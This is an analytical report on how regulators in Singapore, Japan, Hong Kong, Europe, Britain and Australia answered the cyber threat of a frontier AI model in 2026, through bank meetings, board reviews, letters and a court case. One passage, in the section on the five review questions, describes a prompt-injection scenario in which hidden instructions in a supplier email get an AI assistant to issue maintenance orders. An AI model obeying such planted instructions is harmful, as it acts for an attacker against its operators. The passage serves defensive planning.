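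The working group that met on 14 May comprised 36 organisations under a chair from Mizuho, one of Japan's three largest banks, according to Okasaka. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026) lists associations for regional banks, credit cooperatives and labour banks among the members, so these lenders were included at least indirectly. Other members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as Fujitsu, Hitachi and other suppliers to Japanese business. The agency said it would not disclose what the group discussed.

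The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, was also talking to major banks in April. It told Reuters that it would form a taskforce with the private sector and introduce a framework for testing how well banks respond to and recover from attacks (techpartner.news, *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*). Both had been launched by early June (Fintech News Hong Kong, *Hong Kong Banks Urged to Upgrade Defenses for AI-Driven Cyberattacks*, 2026).

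### Singapore's meeting and its taskforce

Singapore's financial sector lead is the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. MAS took its first public step on 20 April, when a spokesperson said that financial institutions needed to "redouble efforts" to strengthen their defences, close vulnerabilities and install patches promptly, according to Suvarna's *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears*. MAS was also working with CSA, which had published an advisory on frontier AI five days earlier.

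MAS also called in chief executives. This became public on 5 May, when Tan Kiat How told Parliament on behalf of the digital ministry (MDDI) that MAS "has convened the CEOs of major financial institutions" to discuss the threat and "drive collective action on technology and cyber resilience". Tan did not give a date, a guest list or any agreed measures, and neither did the next day's newspaper report, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026).

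Tan knew of no local bank with access to Mythos, and the government had no access either. It is therefore unlikely that anyone from a local bank at the chief executives' meeting could describe what the model had found in that bank's systems. Their American counterparts soon gained access.

The meeting did have a visible sequel. On 28 July MAS and ABS (2026) announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce (ACT), whose members had been working together since May. ABS is the Association of Banks in Singapore, the industry's trade body. The other members named in the announcement are:

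- DBS, OCBC and UOB, the three big local banks
- Singapore Exchange, which runs the stock market
- Network for Electronic Transfers (NETS), which handles electronic payments
- Banking Computer Services, which runs clearing systems for payments between banks

The choice of members makes sense for a small group that has to move quickly. Customers of every bank depend on the payment and clearing companies, so better defences there also protect banks outside the taskforce. But the announcement lists no insurer, foreign bank or AI developer. ABS can speak for its other members, and the taskforce may consult other organisations. Still, the Japanese group included suppliers and AI companies alongside the banks, while the Singaporean one apparently has to approach them as non-members.

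The first of the taskforce's three lines of work is collaboration. Financial firms are to share their experience of using AI for security and to work with outside experts. For example, a bank that found an AI tool gave its security team too many false alarms could warn its competitors before they try it.

The second line of work, which MAS and ABS call "capability uplift", combines training for defenders with proof-of-concept trials, which are small experiments to see whether an AI tool works before a bank relies on it. It is the most likely to produce evidence, although the July announcement included no results.

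The third is guidance on new measures and controls to help firms detect, prevent and respond to AI-enabled attacks. Firms outside the taskforce will probably get most of their benefit from this guidance, but MAS and ABS set no date for it. They also did not say how they would measure whether the taskforce had made banks safer. Vincent Loy, the chief technology officer of MAS, said the sector had to respond "with urgency", yet the public heard nothing about the taskforce for at least its first two months.

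### What a meeting can do that a rule cannot

A regulator can call in the banks almost immediately and with little effort. The table shows how quickly each authority acted and how much the public could learn.

| Authority | Meeting with banks | Days after the Mythos announcement | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and Federal Reserve | 7 April | 0 | That it took place, and its general purpose |
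| Canada's finance ministry and central bank | 10 April | 3 | That it took place, and its topic |
| Bank of England, through CMORG | 22 April | 15 | A joint statement, then guidance in June |
| Japan's Financial Services Agency | 24 April | 17 | A press conference, then a list of working group members |
| MAS | By 5 May | At most 28 | A sentence in Parliament, then the taskforce announcement in July |
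| ECB | 26 May | 49 | The planned agenda |

Formal demands took longer. The ECB sent banks a written request only on 7 July, 91 days after the announcement, and gave them until 31 October to answer. A detailed rule drafted in April would have relied on British test results that were out of date within weeks. Similarly, Katayama refused to set a target date for Japan's working group because Mythos had appeared only weeks before and something else might follow.

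Meeting quickly is of little use unless someone there knows something the others do not. Bessent and Powell could draw on whatever Anthropic had told American officials, and the ECB hoped to learn from American banks that had used the model. Such meetings cannot work without some secrecy, because no bank wants to publish the weaknesses in its own systems, though it may describe them privately to its supervisor and a few competitors.

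A regulator can also use a meeting to settle conflicting priorities. Every authority told banks to patch faster, which they could have done equally well by letter. But a bank that takes its payment app offline for three nights to install urgent updates will annoy its customers, and it may worry that the regulator will treat the interruption as a failure. A supervisor that hears this from several banks at once can tell them all which interruptions it will tolerate and which other work can wait. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, later made a concession of this kind in writing. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on their defences.

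It matters who attends these meetings, because a head of security can recommend replacing an old system, but the chief executive can fund the work and decide to stop a service while engineers do it. Capital rules do not directly get old systems replaced. American regulators already require banks to hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures, which may keep a bank solvent after an attack but won't get its payment system running again.

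It is much less clear whether the executives acted after the meetings. Citigroup's finance chief said the bank was treating Mythos with the urgency it required, but this is weak evidence because any bank would be expected to say the same. None of the authorities has published figures for extra spending, faster patching or flaws repaired as a result of its meeting. The banks also made no public commitments, so outsiders cannot hold them to any.

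The ECB's July letter gave banks a specific task and a deadline, which had been missing. Buch asked each bank to send an action plan by 31 October with concrete measures, resources, named responsibilities and a timetable. A bank that sends no plan by then has plainly not done what its supervisor asked, whereas a chief executive can leave a meeting and do nothing. Supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress, and the ECB would compare all the plans and share its conclusions. Buch tied the request to the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that already binds banks. On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning about frontier AI. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models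 could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026).

The meetings also largely missed smaller firms. The American meeting included only systemically important banks, and the British and Singaporean groups centred on the largest institutions. Yet the clearest result of the AI Security Institute's April tests was that Mythos could break into small, weakly defended networks, which a minor lender or broker is more likely to have than Citigroup. Large banks employ specialists who would have read about Mythos anyway, so they least needed the warning, although their failure would do the most damage.

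Some authorities tried to reach more institutions. CMORG planned a larger meeting for early May and held a webinar on 14 May, and Japan gave seats to the small banks' associations. In Hong Kong, the HKMA sent its *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) to the chief executive of every institution it authorises on 2 June. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reported that the territory's securities regulator sent a similar reminder to brokers, fund managers and virtual-asset platforms on the same day. A small broker may still lack the staff to act on such a letter.

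## May 2026: Singapore asks boards to review their cyber defences

MAS called in the banks' chief executives, but banking is only one of Singapore's 11 critical sectors, and CSA had to reach the owners of critical systems in all of them. It first issued a technical alert on 13 April, six days after the Mythos announcement, and a public advisory on 15 April. On 5 May it wrote to the owners' boards and asked them to check whether their defences were still good enough.

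### The April advice

CSA's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), the document of 15 April, was for organisations of every kind. CSA wrote that the new models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours. It had seen no sign that anyone was misusing them. It nevertheless told organisations to take six measures immediately:

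- Repair all critical and high-severity flaws on systems that face the internet.
- Require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, wherever administrators log in. If a system cannot support this, accept connections only from approved addresses.
- Find any development or test systems that are exposed to the internet, and restrict access to them or disconnect them.
- Tighten the settings of cloud services, starting with anything the public can reach.
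- Remove access rights that people and programs do not need, and close dormant accounts.
- Switch on protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a service with traffic until it fails.

Few of the measures on this list are specific to AI, and most would have been good advice five years earlier. CSA argued that neglecting them had become more dangerous. Patching does not stop a zero-day attack like UNC3886's, but tighter access rights can limit how far the intruder gets.

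The longer-term advice included dividing networks into segments, checking suppliers' security and monitoring systems continuously. CSA also wanted organisations to treat serious flaws as "urgent security incidents rather than routine maintenance tasks". It recommended automatic patching where feasible, after testing in an isolated environment. But it did not specify how many days organisations should take to install patches, and it gave no separate advice for operational technology, where automatic patching often cannot be used.

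The law firm Baker McKenzie told clients that the advisory was not binding but indicated what CSA expected of them, and suggested that they document the steps they took. This record could help a company that later has to explain its actions to a regulator.

A security team can carry out some of these measures on its own, such as closing dormant accounts, which it can do in an afternoon. But it usually cannot disconnect a test system that another department needs, shut down a treatment plant for a day or hire a night shift. More senior people make those decisions, and they rarely read technical advisories.

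### The letter of 5 May and its five questions

David Koh, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity, addressed the letter to the boards and senior leaders of all CII owners. He wrote that frontier AI had "materially shifted the cyber security baseline" within a month, according to Computer Weekly's *CSA: Take AI cyber threats to the boardroom*. He added that the assumptions behind owners' controls and incident plans "may no longer be valid".

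Tan Kiat How, the senior minister of state, told Parliament about the letter the same day. He gave two examples of attackers already using AI. Google had reported in 2025 on PROMPTFLUX, malicious software that consults an AI model during an attack and rewrites parts of its own code to avoid detection. In 2024, criminals had used a fake video call with a company's finance chief to trick an employee into transferring $25.6 million. Neither example involved a model discovering a new flaw, and Tan said the government had not yet seen AI agents run a whole campaign on their own. The government expected such attacks and was asking boards to prepare for them.

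Koh asked each board to commission a review of the organisation's cyber risk, built around five questions.

**Do the risk assessments account for AI?** A risk assessment rates each danger by its likelihood and potential harm, often relying on unwritten assumptions. A rail operator may have rated an attack on its signalling controllers as very unlikely because only a state could afford to search such obscure equipment for flaws. If a cheap model can do that search, the rating is wrong even though nothing at the railway has changed. Koh wanted the review to cover both IT and OT, which the April advisory had not done explicitly.

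The review should check whether the owner can see all its critical systems, internet-facing equipment, cloud services and dependence on other companies, according to The Online Citizen's *CSA orders critical infrastructure owners to review cybersecurity as AI threats escalate* (2026). It should also cover privileged access, meaning accounts that can change settings or switch off protections. Tan told Parliament that most breaches begin with something nobody is managing, such as a forgotten server or a cloud account that a department opened without telling the IT team. He gave no figures. AI makes the problem worse because an automated attacker can check every address a company owns, including those the company has forgotten.

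This question also extends the review beyond the designated systems to the owners' suppliers, which did not receive Koh's letter. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, the government offers smaller firms guidance and pays up to 70% of eligible firms' costs for security advice.

**Is the organisation fast enough?** Koh asked about managing vulnerabilities, installing patches, monitoring systems and responding to incidents. Boards have to consider these together because a company that patches slowly can partly make up for it by spotting intruders quickly, which is its only option against a zero-day that has no patch yet. How fast is fast enough depends on the attacker, and CSA didn't set a target speed. An average can also mislead a board. If a company patches 900 laptops overnight but takes six weeks to patch one gateway, its average will look excellent despite the serious risk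 from the unpatched gateway.

Yip Hon Weng, a member of parliament, asked how operators could patch quickly without interrupting services. Tan replied that this was an old problem with established solutions. In a staged rollout, engineers patch a few machines first and continue only if those work. They also test a rollback procedure beforehand, so that they can return to the old version if the new one fails. Both methods work well for a bank with a thousand identical servers, but they help less at a plant with a single controller, which cannot be patched in stages.

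Owners were to examine how they govern their own AI tools, particularly those that handle sensitive data, write software or connect to critical systems. For example, if an AI assistant reads emails from suppliers and can issue maintenance orders, an attacker might hide instructions in an email and get the assistant to carry them out. The attacker would not need to exploit a flaw in conventional software.

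Tan referred owners to CSA's guidance on agentic AI, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. The guidance was then still a discussion paper, published in October 2025. CSA released the final version on 17 June, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026). A board that started its review in May would have had to work from the discussion paper.

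The last question was whether the owner could use AI to detect attacks, sort alarms by urgency and respond. Tan said the government was developing and testing its own tools internally, and would offer them to CII owners "when ready". Until then, owners had to buy or build their own.

The last two questions involve a trade-off. A defensive tool is more useful when it can read more data and disconnect more machines, but it can then do more damage if it makes a mistake or an attacker takes control of it. A bank might reasonably let such a tool disconnect an employee's laptop, but few water companies would let it stop a pump.

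### What boards had to do with the findings

Koh wanted the findings presented to the appropriate board or executive risk committee. An executive committee consists of managers, so an owner could follow the letter and still keep the details from directors who do not work for the company.

Where the review found material gaps, Koh asked for "clear remediation plans and explicit risk acceptance decisions" and, if necessary, changes to security spending. The plans set out how the organisation will close gaps, and the risk acceptance decisions cover any it chooses to leave open. CSA's *Cybersecurity Code of Practice for Critical Information Infrastructure* (2022) defines "residual risk" as the risk left after all protective measures, and "risk appetite" as the amount of risk an owner is willing to accept. The code already required the appropriate level of senior management to make any decision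 to accept residual risk.

Making these decisions explicit matters because an organisation that does nothing about a flaw has accepted the risk anyway. If the decision is in writing, someone has to put their name to it, and a later board can ask whether the reasons still hold. But a written decision does not make the flaw any less dangerous, and a busy committee may be tempted to accept risks because that is much quicker than paying for repairs.

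Another problem with letting owners decide which risks to accept is that they may accept more than the public would. If a power company leaves a weakness in its control system, most of the harm from a blackout falls on its customers, who had no say in the decision. Regulators therefore have good reason to review these decisions afterwards.

CSA planned to do some of this through the sector leads, talking to them in the following weeks to track progress, learn what difficulties owners faced and discuss what they could do together. By 9 May, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the sector lead for telecoms, had also sent operators an advisory on updating their risk models and their plans for keeping services running, according to *Operators of critical services in S'pore must urgently raise defences* (Sun, 2026).

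The follow-up was looser than for ordinary audits, because Koh set no comparable timetable for gaps that boards discovered in May. When an audit finds that an owner has broken the rules, CSA's code gives the owner 30 working days to send the Commissioner a repair plan with dates. The owner must then complete the work to the Commissioner's satisfaction and report each finished step.

### A request, with an order in reserve

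CSA asked for the reviews but did not order them. Koh wrote "we ask" in the letter, and Siew (2026) noted in *Singapore tells banks, key infrastructure operators to beef up defence* that CSA "stopped short of prescribing a timeline". By the end of June, CSA was calling the contents of the letter "recommendations". Oh wrote that CSA was "urging" boards to act, and Computer Weekly used both "urged" and "asked". The Online Citizen overstated the request when it reported that CSA "orders" the reviews and that Singapore had "directed" owners to carry them out.

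Koh could have issued a direction instead. Under the law, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Power of Commissioner to issue written directions*, a direction can cover a cybersecurity threat, technical standards, the appointment of an auditor or anything else the Commissioner considers necessary for the security of the systems. The May letter did not set a deadline, as every direction must, so ignoring it was not an offence.

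CSA has not publicly explained why it asked boards to review their defences instead of ordering them to. It may have wanted to move quickly, since the Commissioner normally has to announce a direction and consider objections first. The task may also have been poorly suited to an order. Orders work best when compliance is easy to check, as with an instruction to disconnect a particular device by Friday. A board that resented an order to "review its posture" could comply by writing a reassuring report without examining its defences closely.

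Even so, a deadline would have had few drawbacks. Without one, a sector lead that finds an unfinished review in August cannot say that it is late. The European Central Bank did set a deadline in its July letter to banks.

The letter probably had more force than its wording suggests, because owners must already send the Commissioner a copy of their yearly risk assessment within 30 days of completing it. If the Commissioner finds it unsatisfactory, he can direct the owner to take further steps, or appoint another firm to repeat the assessment at the owner's expense, according to the text on Singapore Statutes Online. After 5 May, an owner whose assessment did not mention AI would find it hard to argue that the subject had not been raised. But some owners would not have to complete their next assessment for almost a year.

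Tan reminded Parliament that CSA could "direct and enforce action where necessary", and said it was reviewing the standards and obligations for CII owners. The opposition politician Louis Chua asked what the government was doing for operators besides issuing directives, and whether its work with companies that had access to Mythos had already led to any repairs. In The Online Citizen's account, Tan talked about the general trend in AI and the sharing of intelligence and tools, but did not mention any repairs.

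### An invented example: a water utility's board paper

Northbank Water, an invented company, supplies 300,000 people from two treatment plants. Its security chief spends five weeks on the review and brings a short paper to the board's risk committee on 18 June. The table summarises the answers.

| Question | Northbank's answer |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Last year's assessment assumed that attackers need 30 days to turn a newly released patch into an exploit. The new one assumes one day. |
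| Visibility | The inventory lists 40 devices that face the internet, but a scan finds 41. The extra one is a remote-login server that a pump contractor left behind in 2023. |
| Speed | Urgent patches take 16 days on office systems and up to seven months on plant controllers. Nobody watches the alarms at night. |
| The company's own AI | Engineers use an AI assistant to write maintenance reports. It cannot reach plant systems or passwords, so no change is necessary. |
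| AI in defence | The company uses none. A tool that ranks alarms by urgency would help a night shift but could not replace it. |

The first answer changes the meaning of the third. Under the old assumption, Northbank installed urgent office patches 14 days before an attacker could exploit the flaw. Under the new one, it is exposed for 15 days each time, even though its patching team works as fast as it did last year.

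The committee makes three decisions, the first of which is a repair. Engineers disconnect the forgotten server that afternoon, and from now on the contractor will log in through the company's main gateway with a second proof of identity. The head of operations has until the end of the month to check whether other contractors have left equipment behind.

The second decision is to accept a risk. The controllers that dose chlorine at the older plant have a known flaw, but installing the patch means a restart. Until the plant's reserve treatment line is repaired in November, a restart would cut off 120,000 people for most of a day. The committee accepts the risk until 30 November, in the chief executive's name, on condition that engineers separate the controllers from the office network and operators test the chlorine level by hand every four hours. If anyone publishes an exploit for the flaw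 before then, the acceptance lapses and the chief executive decides whether to stop the plant.

The third decision moves S$700,000 from replacing office laptops to a night security shift, which will use the alarm-ranking tool. The shift may also install urgent patches on office systems without waiting for the weekly approval meeting. If this cuts patching time from 16 days to three, Northbank's exposure under the new assumption falls from 15 days to two.

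Northbank could have written an accurate but much worse paper, saying only that the company keeps an inventory of its equipment, that patching follows company policy and that management is monitoring developments in AI. That paper would have given the committee nothing to decide. Whether directors notice the difference depends on how much they know about the subject.

### What boards are good for

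The main argument for involving boards is their authority. The security chief could not have taken money from the laptop budget or decided that 120,000 people might lose their water for a day. Boards can also settle disputes between departments that are each doing their job, such as when a plant's manager wants it to run without interruption and the security team wants to restart it.

Shanmugam, the national security minister, told reporters on 9 May that responsibility for cyber defences "cannot be delegated to the IT departments alone" and that directors had to say "We are responsible for it", Sun reported. This responsibility gives directors a reason to ask questions but does not help them understand the answers.

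The most detailed evidence on this point comes from *Inexpert Supervision*, a US study by Lowry, Vance and Vance in *Management Science*. They interviewed 20 company directors (five of whom had worked in cybersecurity), 11 security executives and seven consultants who advise boards. They concluded that directors without expertise provide mostly symbolic oversight, even when they work hard and do the same things as expert directors. These directors receive reports and ask questions, but the questions tend to be general ("How are we doing?") or prompted by the news ("Could that happen to us?").

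A consultant told the researchers that a director's first question reveals little, because anyone can look one up. Follow-up questions matter more, because the director has to understand the previous answer to ask them. At Northbank, a director might ask how long urgent patches take and move on after hearing "16 days", whereas an expert would then ask how long an attacker needs to exploit the flaw.

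Participants disagreed about whether this was a problem. All five expert directors, and 12 of the 13 executives and consultants whose views the researchers could classify, said that expertise substantially affects the quality of questions. Only three of 13 non-expert directors agreed. The non-experts may not have known what they were missing, as the researchers believe. The expert directors also had some interest in saying that expertise matters, though the executives had little to gain from tougher questioning.

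Lowry and colleagues also describe "circular governance", in which security chiefs shape the standards by which boards judge them. One chief gave the board a list of questions to ask. Some also make their reports more favourable than the facts justify. The researchers asked another 33 security chiefs what share of their profession does this, whether for their own sake or for a superior's, and the median answer was 40%. These were guesses about colleagues, but only one of the 33 said that nobody does it.

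Koh's five questions are open to the same problem. Northbank's security chief wrote the paper on Northbank's security, and a less honest one might have quietly removed the forgotten server and left it out of the paper. One director in the study, an expert, dealt with this problem by persuading the board to commission an independent review. The company's security chief later admitted that the review would not have happened without the director, and that it had forced the team to measure its own progress. A non-expert director elsewhere also tried to get involved, by meeting the security managers every two months. One of those managers said the meetings amounted to three or four hours of training for the director.

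The study has limits. The researchers found interviewees through other interviewees, which can produce a like-minded group. They judged the quality of oversight from what people said about it, and did not test whether companies with expert directors suffer fewer attacks.

Frank's doctoral thesis at Drexel University, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, came closer to testing this. It found that companies with a board cybersecurity committee were less likely to suffer a data breach. The statistical model controlled for differences between companies that stay constant over time, such as being in an industry that attracts hackers. It could not rule out that a company hired a better security chief in the same year it set up the committee, and that the chief was the reason for fewer breaches. Frank also cautioned that boards need more than formal structures or directors with specialised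 backgrounds. This tempers the conclusion of Lowry and colleagues, since expert directors add little if they don't use their expertise.

Neither study looked at Singapore, where boards may start from a better position. Fewer than 15% of the 1,000 American companies whose filings Lowry and colleagues examined disclosed a director with cybersecurity expertise, whereas all disclosed a financial expert. Singapore's 2022 code required every CII owner to have at least one board member with "knowledge and awareness of cybersecurity matters". The revised code later extended the responsibility to entire boards, according to Singapore Law Watch. But a director could probably satisfy the 2022 code after a good training course, whereas the American researchers counted directors as experts only if they had been directly responsible for managing cybersecurity.

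Boards are also slow. Those in the American study received security reports yearly, quarterly or, in some cases, every two months. A board that meets four times a year can't decide on individual patches, but it can decide in advance who may take a service offline, for how long and under what circumstances. Northbank's committee made similar decisions in advance when it let the night shift patch office systems without approval and set out what would happen if someone published an exploit for the chlorine controllers.

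Such reviews are most likely to fail by becoming paperwork exercises. In a 2025 survey of 162 directors of American public companies, part of its *Governance Surveys*, the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) found that 71% of boards had reviewed their company's plan for responding to a breach in the previous year, but only 33% had taken part in a test of it. A test can show whether the person named in the plan answers a call at three in the morning. Koh's questions include whether incident response is fast enough, which a board can hardly judge from the plan alone.

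Lowry and colleagues wrote, as a lesson for regulators, that "governance checklists are not enough" (*The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). Koh's five questions are better than most checklists because several of them can't be answered honestly without a number or a list of equipment, but they still depend on someone in the room being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

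### No published results

Neither CSA nor the sector leads appear to have published any results from the reviews, such as how many boards completed one, how many flaws they found, how many risks they accepted or whether anyone now patches faster. In its 30 June statement, the closest thing to a progress report, CSA said only that it "will continue working closely with CII owners" on the recommendations and has begun specialised training for security staff in the critical sectors.

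On the day of the letter, Tan told Parliament that he had visited all 11 sectors over the past year and found that senior executives and directors were "not taking this lightly". However, these were his impressions from meetings held before the reviews began, and executives have good reason to appear serious in front of a minister.

Keeping individual reviews secret makes sense, since a list of a power company's unpatched controllers would help an attacker. Combined figures for all 11 sectors would be much less sensitive. CSA could publish the share of boards that finished a review, or the typical time owners take to patch internet-facing systems before and after a review, without identifying any owner.

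## April to June 2026: other governments write to company leaders

Singapore's May letter went only to the owners of critical systems, whom CSA already regulated. Other governments wrote to far more companies, including many that don't run critical systems but sell software or services to companies that do.

The British government wrote first, on 15 April, eight days after the Mythos announcement. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) is an open letter from the technology secretary and the security minister to the country's business leaders. On 30 April APRA (2026), which oversees the financial soundness of Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to the firms it supervises. ASIC, Australia's markets regulator, wrote to licensed financial firms and their directors on 8 May. On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026), from the intelligence-sharing group of Australia,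 Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint statement for leaders in every sector.

| | British open letter | APRA letter | ASIC letter | Five Eyes statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | All business leaders | Banks, insurers and pension funds under APRA's supervision | Licensees, market participants and their directors | Leaders in any sector, including vendors |
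| Legal basis | None | Existing prudential standards | Existing licence obligations | None |
| Actions asked for | Discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate, use the NCSC's advice and alerts | Improve boards' grasp of AI, patch in good time, control AI tools and their suppliers | Twelve steps, including prompt patching, regular access reviews and practised incident plans | Reduce exposure, patch faster, deal with old systems, tighten access, prepare for incidents |
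| Deadline | None, but boards that have not recently discussed cyber risk should do so at their next meeting | None | None, but firms should act "now" | None |
| Follow-up | A regulator's letter in April and a voluntary pledge in July | Industry roundtables with ASIC in June and July | Industry roundtables with APRA in June and July | None announced |

### Common ground and particular demands

All the governments told boards to take charge of cybersecurity themselves. They also all wanted companies to keep software up to date, control who can log in, and prepare for defences or systems to fail.

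The British letter made the most basic requests. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that covers common weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords, and to join Early Warning, a free NCSC service that alerts organisations to possible attacks. They quoted AISI's estimate of how fast AI capabilities were growing, but did not ask companies to patch faster.

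APRA's letter grew out of a review of selected large firms in late 2025, so it dealt as much with firms' own AI tools as with those of attackers. APRA found that many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge managers about AI and relied too heavily on vendors' presentations. The American researchers found much the same with directors who had no security expertise. APRA also found that patching schedules had not consistently kept up with faster attacks. Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, described the letter as the regulator's first published expectations of boards specifically about AI. For example, APRA expects boards to agree in advance what would trigger action if an AI system stopped working as expected.

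Half of ASIC's twelve steps closely follow advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber agency, as summarised in *Government bodies and regulators sound warnings on developments in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from AICD, the company directors' institute. Two of the other steps respond directly to what AI has changed. Like Elderson at the European Central Bank, ASIC wanted firms to consider the combined effect of small weaknesses. A forgotten test server and an account with more access than it needs may each deserve a low rating, but together they could let an intruder reach the customer database. ASIC also told firms to consider how daily patching may make it harder to find, test and approve critical updates.

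The Five Eyes agencies paid the most attention to the problems of power and water companies. They warned that late patches were especially risky for "operational systems with long update cycles" and called unsupported systems "strategic liabilities". They advised isolating any system that does not need an outside connection. They did not explain how to patch systems in a plant that cannot shut down, and Satter (2026) described the three-page statement as "light on details". Replacing old industrial equipment can take years, but the agencies expected frontier AI to transform attack and defence within months.

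### How a licence gives ASIC's letter force

A shop or a furniture maker can ignore the British letter without breaking any law, but ASIC wrote to licence holders, who have legal duties under section 912A of Australia's Corporations Act. They must provide their services "efficiently, honestly and fairly" and have adequate resources and risk management systems. These duties do not mention cyberattacks, but the Federal Court applied them to one in February 2026.

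The case concerned FIIG Securities, a firm that sells bonds and looks after about A$3 billion of clients' assets. In 2023 attackers stole about 385 gigabytes of its data, including passport and bank details, and FIIG had to warn some 18,000 clients. According to ASIC, the firm did not require a second proof of identity from staff logging in remotely. It also had no structured plan for updating important software and no qualified staff watching for alerts. These failures lasted more than four years.

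The court ordered FIIG to pay a A$2.5 million penalty and A$500,000 towards ASIC's costs. The penalty came to about 20% of FIIG's net assets, according to the law firm Moray & Agnew's note on the case, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*. FIIG must also pay an independent expert to identify what it still needs to fix. It must agree an end date for the work with ASIC, and its chief executive must attest that the work is done. These were the first civil penalties the court had imposed for poor cybersecurity under the general licence duties.

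In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, the judge, Derrington (2026), noted that a successful attack does not prove that a firm broke the law, because it would be "all but impossible to prevent every cyber attack". The law requires protection that is adequate for the size of the business, the information it holds and the risks it faces. This standard can therefore rise without any change to the Act. As attackers get faster, a patching schedule that was adequate in 2023 may no longer be adequate.

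This is why ASIC could write that its twelve steps were "not new expectations" and still put pressure on firms. ASIC wanted boards to have evidence that their defences work, such as test results, audit findings and independent checks, rather than rely only on managers' assurances. Boards could also show this evidence to a court.

ASIC asked licensees to "please ensure" that their boards and risk committees discussed the letter. Its press release used the word "required", but neither document cites a legal power to demand this. *The clock is at a minute to midnight* (Steenkamp, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) advised clients to treat the letter as a clear regulatory expectation, not a suggestion.

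The judge in the FIIG case did not have to decide how much security is enough, because FIIG had admitted the breaches and agreed the penalty with ASIC. FIIG's failings were also basic. ASIC would find it much harder to win a case against a firm that has all the usual controls but takes two weeks to install an urgent patch.

APRA proposed no additional requirements "at this stage", but its letter is similarly backed by existing binding standards on information security and operational risk. APRA also threatened enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

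Even the British appeal gained some legal weight when Ofcom, the communications regulator, took it up. On 21 April, Ofcom wrote to the operators of essential services that it oversees. In *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) told them to assess the risks from frontier AI and act on them "in line with your security duties", and said Ofcom would contact them to review their progress. This short letter probably mattered more to telecoms companies than the one from two ministers.

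### AI as a defence

The ministers and agencies disagreed most visibly about whether companies should use AI to defend themselves. Kendall and Jarvis did not suggest it, although a week later Jarvis asked leading AI companies to help the government build AI-powered defences, according to the UK government. APRA wrote that better security "could" include using AI to find and fix flaws, and listed automated searches for vulnerabilities among the controls it expects. ASIC recommended defensive AI "where appropriate", but told firms in its press release to strengthen the basics without waiting for advanced tools. The Five Eyes agencies went furthest, writing that attackers were already using AI to move faster and that defenders "must do the same".

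Experience in Australia supports the more cautious wording. APRA had observed that firms were already using AI to find flaws but struggled to repair them as quickly. A firm with 400 known flaws and two people to fix them gains little from a tool that finds 300 more, unless the tool also helps decide which flaws are urgent or helps write the repairs.

In June and July, the Australian regulators APRA and ASIC discussed frontier AI with more than 380 organisations at nine roundtables. *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reported that participants were increasingly interested in defensive AI, but that tools firms could govern, measure and use on a large scale remained limited. Badly governed tools could also create new risks. The Five Eyes agencies were probably right about where defence is heading, but many firms could not have done what the agencies asked in June.

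### The makers of the software

A bank or a water company can install patches, but it usually cannot repair the software it buys. Only the Five Eyes agencies addressed software vendors directly. They wrote that products must be secure by design and secure by default as standard practice. For example, the maker of a remote-login gateway would test how it handles a very long user name before selling it, and would ship it with a second proof of identity already switched on. The agencies did not say which vendors had fallen short, and they set no deadline or penalty.

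The other letters dealt with vendors through their customers. Kendall and Jarvis asked companies to require Cyber Essentials certification from their suppliers, but the certificate covers a supplier's own security and does not show that its products are free of flaws. ASIC told licensees to manage third-party risks and, where appropriate, to use AI to secure software before release.

APRA's demands were the most detailed, though they mainly concerned AI suppliers. It said firms should know every company their AI services depend on, including their suppliers' suppliers, and should have contracts that let them audit those services and learn of important changes to a model. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small lender has much less influence over a global technology company. APRA had found that few firms had tested a plan for replacing a critical AI provider. None of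 the four appeals placed a legal duty on the companies that make the software.

### Is it just ordinary security advice?

Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who had called the Mythos announcement a publicity exercise, pointed out that the Five Eyes' recommendations were years or even decades old. In Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, he traced them to a US Senate hearing in 1998, though he still thought the advice excellent. The British letter is open to the same criticism. According to the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026), ministers had asked the heads of leading companies for much the same three actions in October 2025, six months before Mythos became publicly known.

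Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the steps against AI-driven attacks were "the same cyber hygiene measures" as before, and the Five Eyes agencies said the actions they recommended are "not new, but are now urgent". According to the AICD's summary, ASD's position was that existing controls still work against AI-enabled attacks if organisations implement them properly. OODA Loop's *Don’t let AI distract from cybersecurity basics, officials and executives warn* reports that Jason Bilnoski, an FBI cyber official, said in September that the measures which would have prevented past attacks would also prevent those of the next 18 months.

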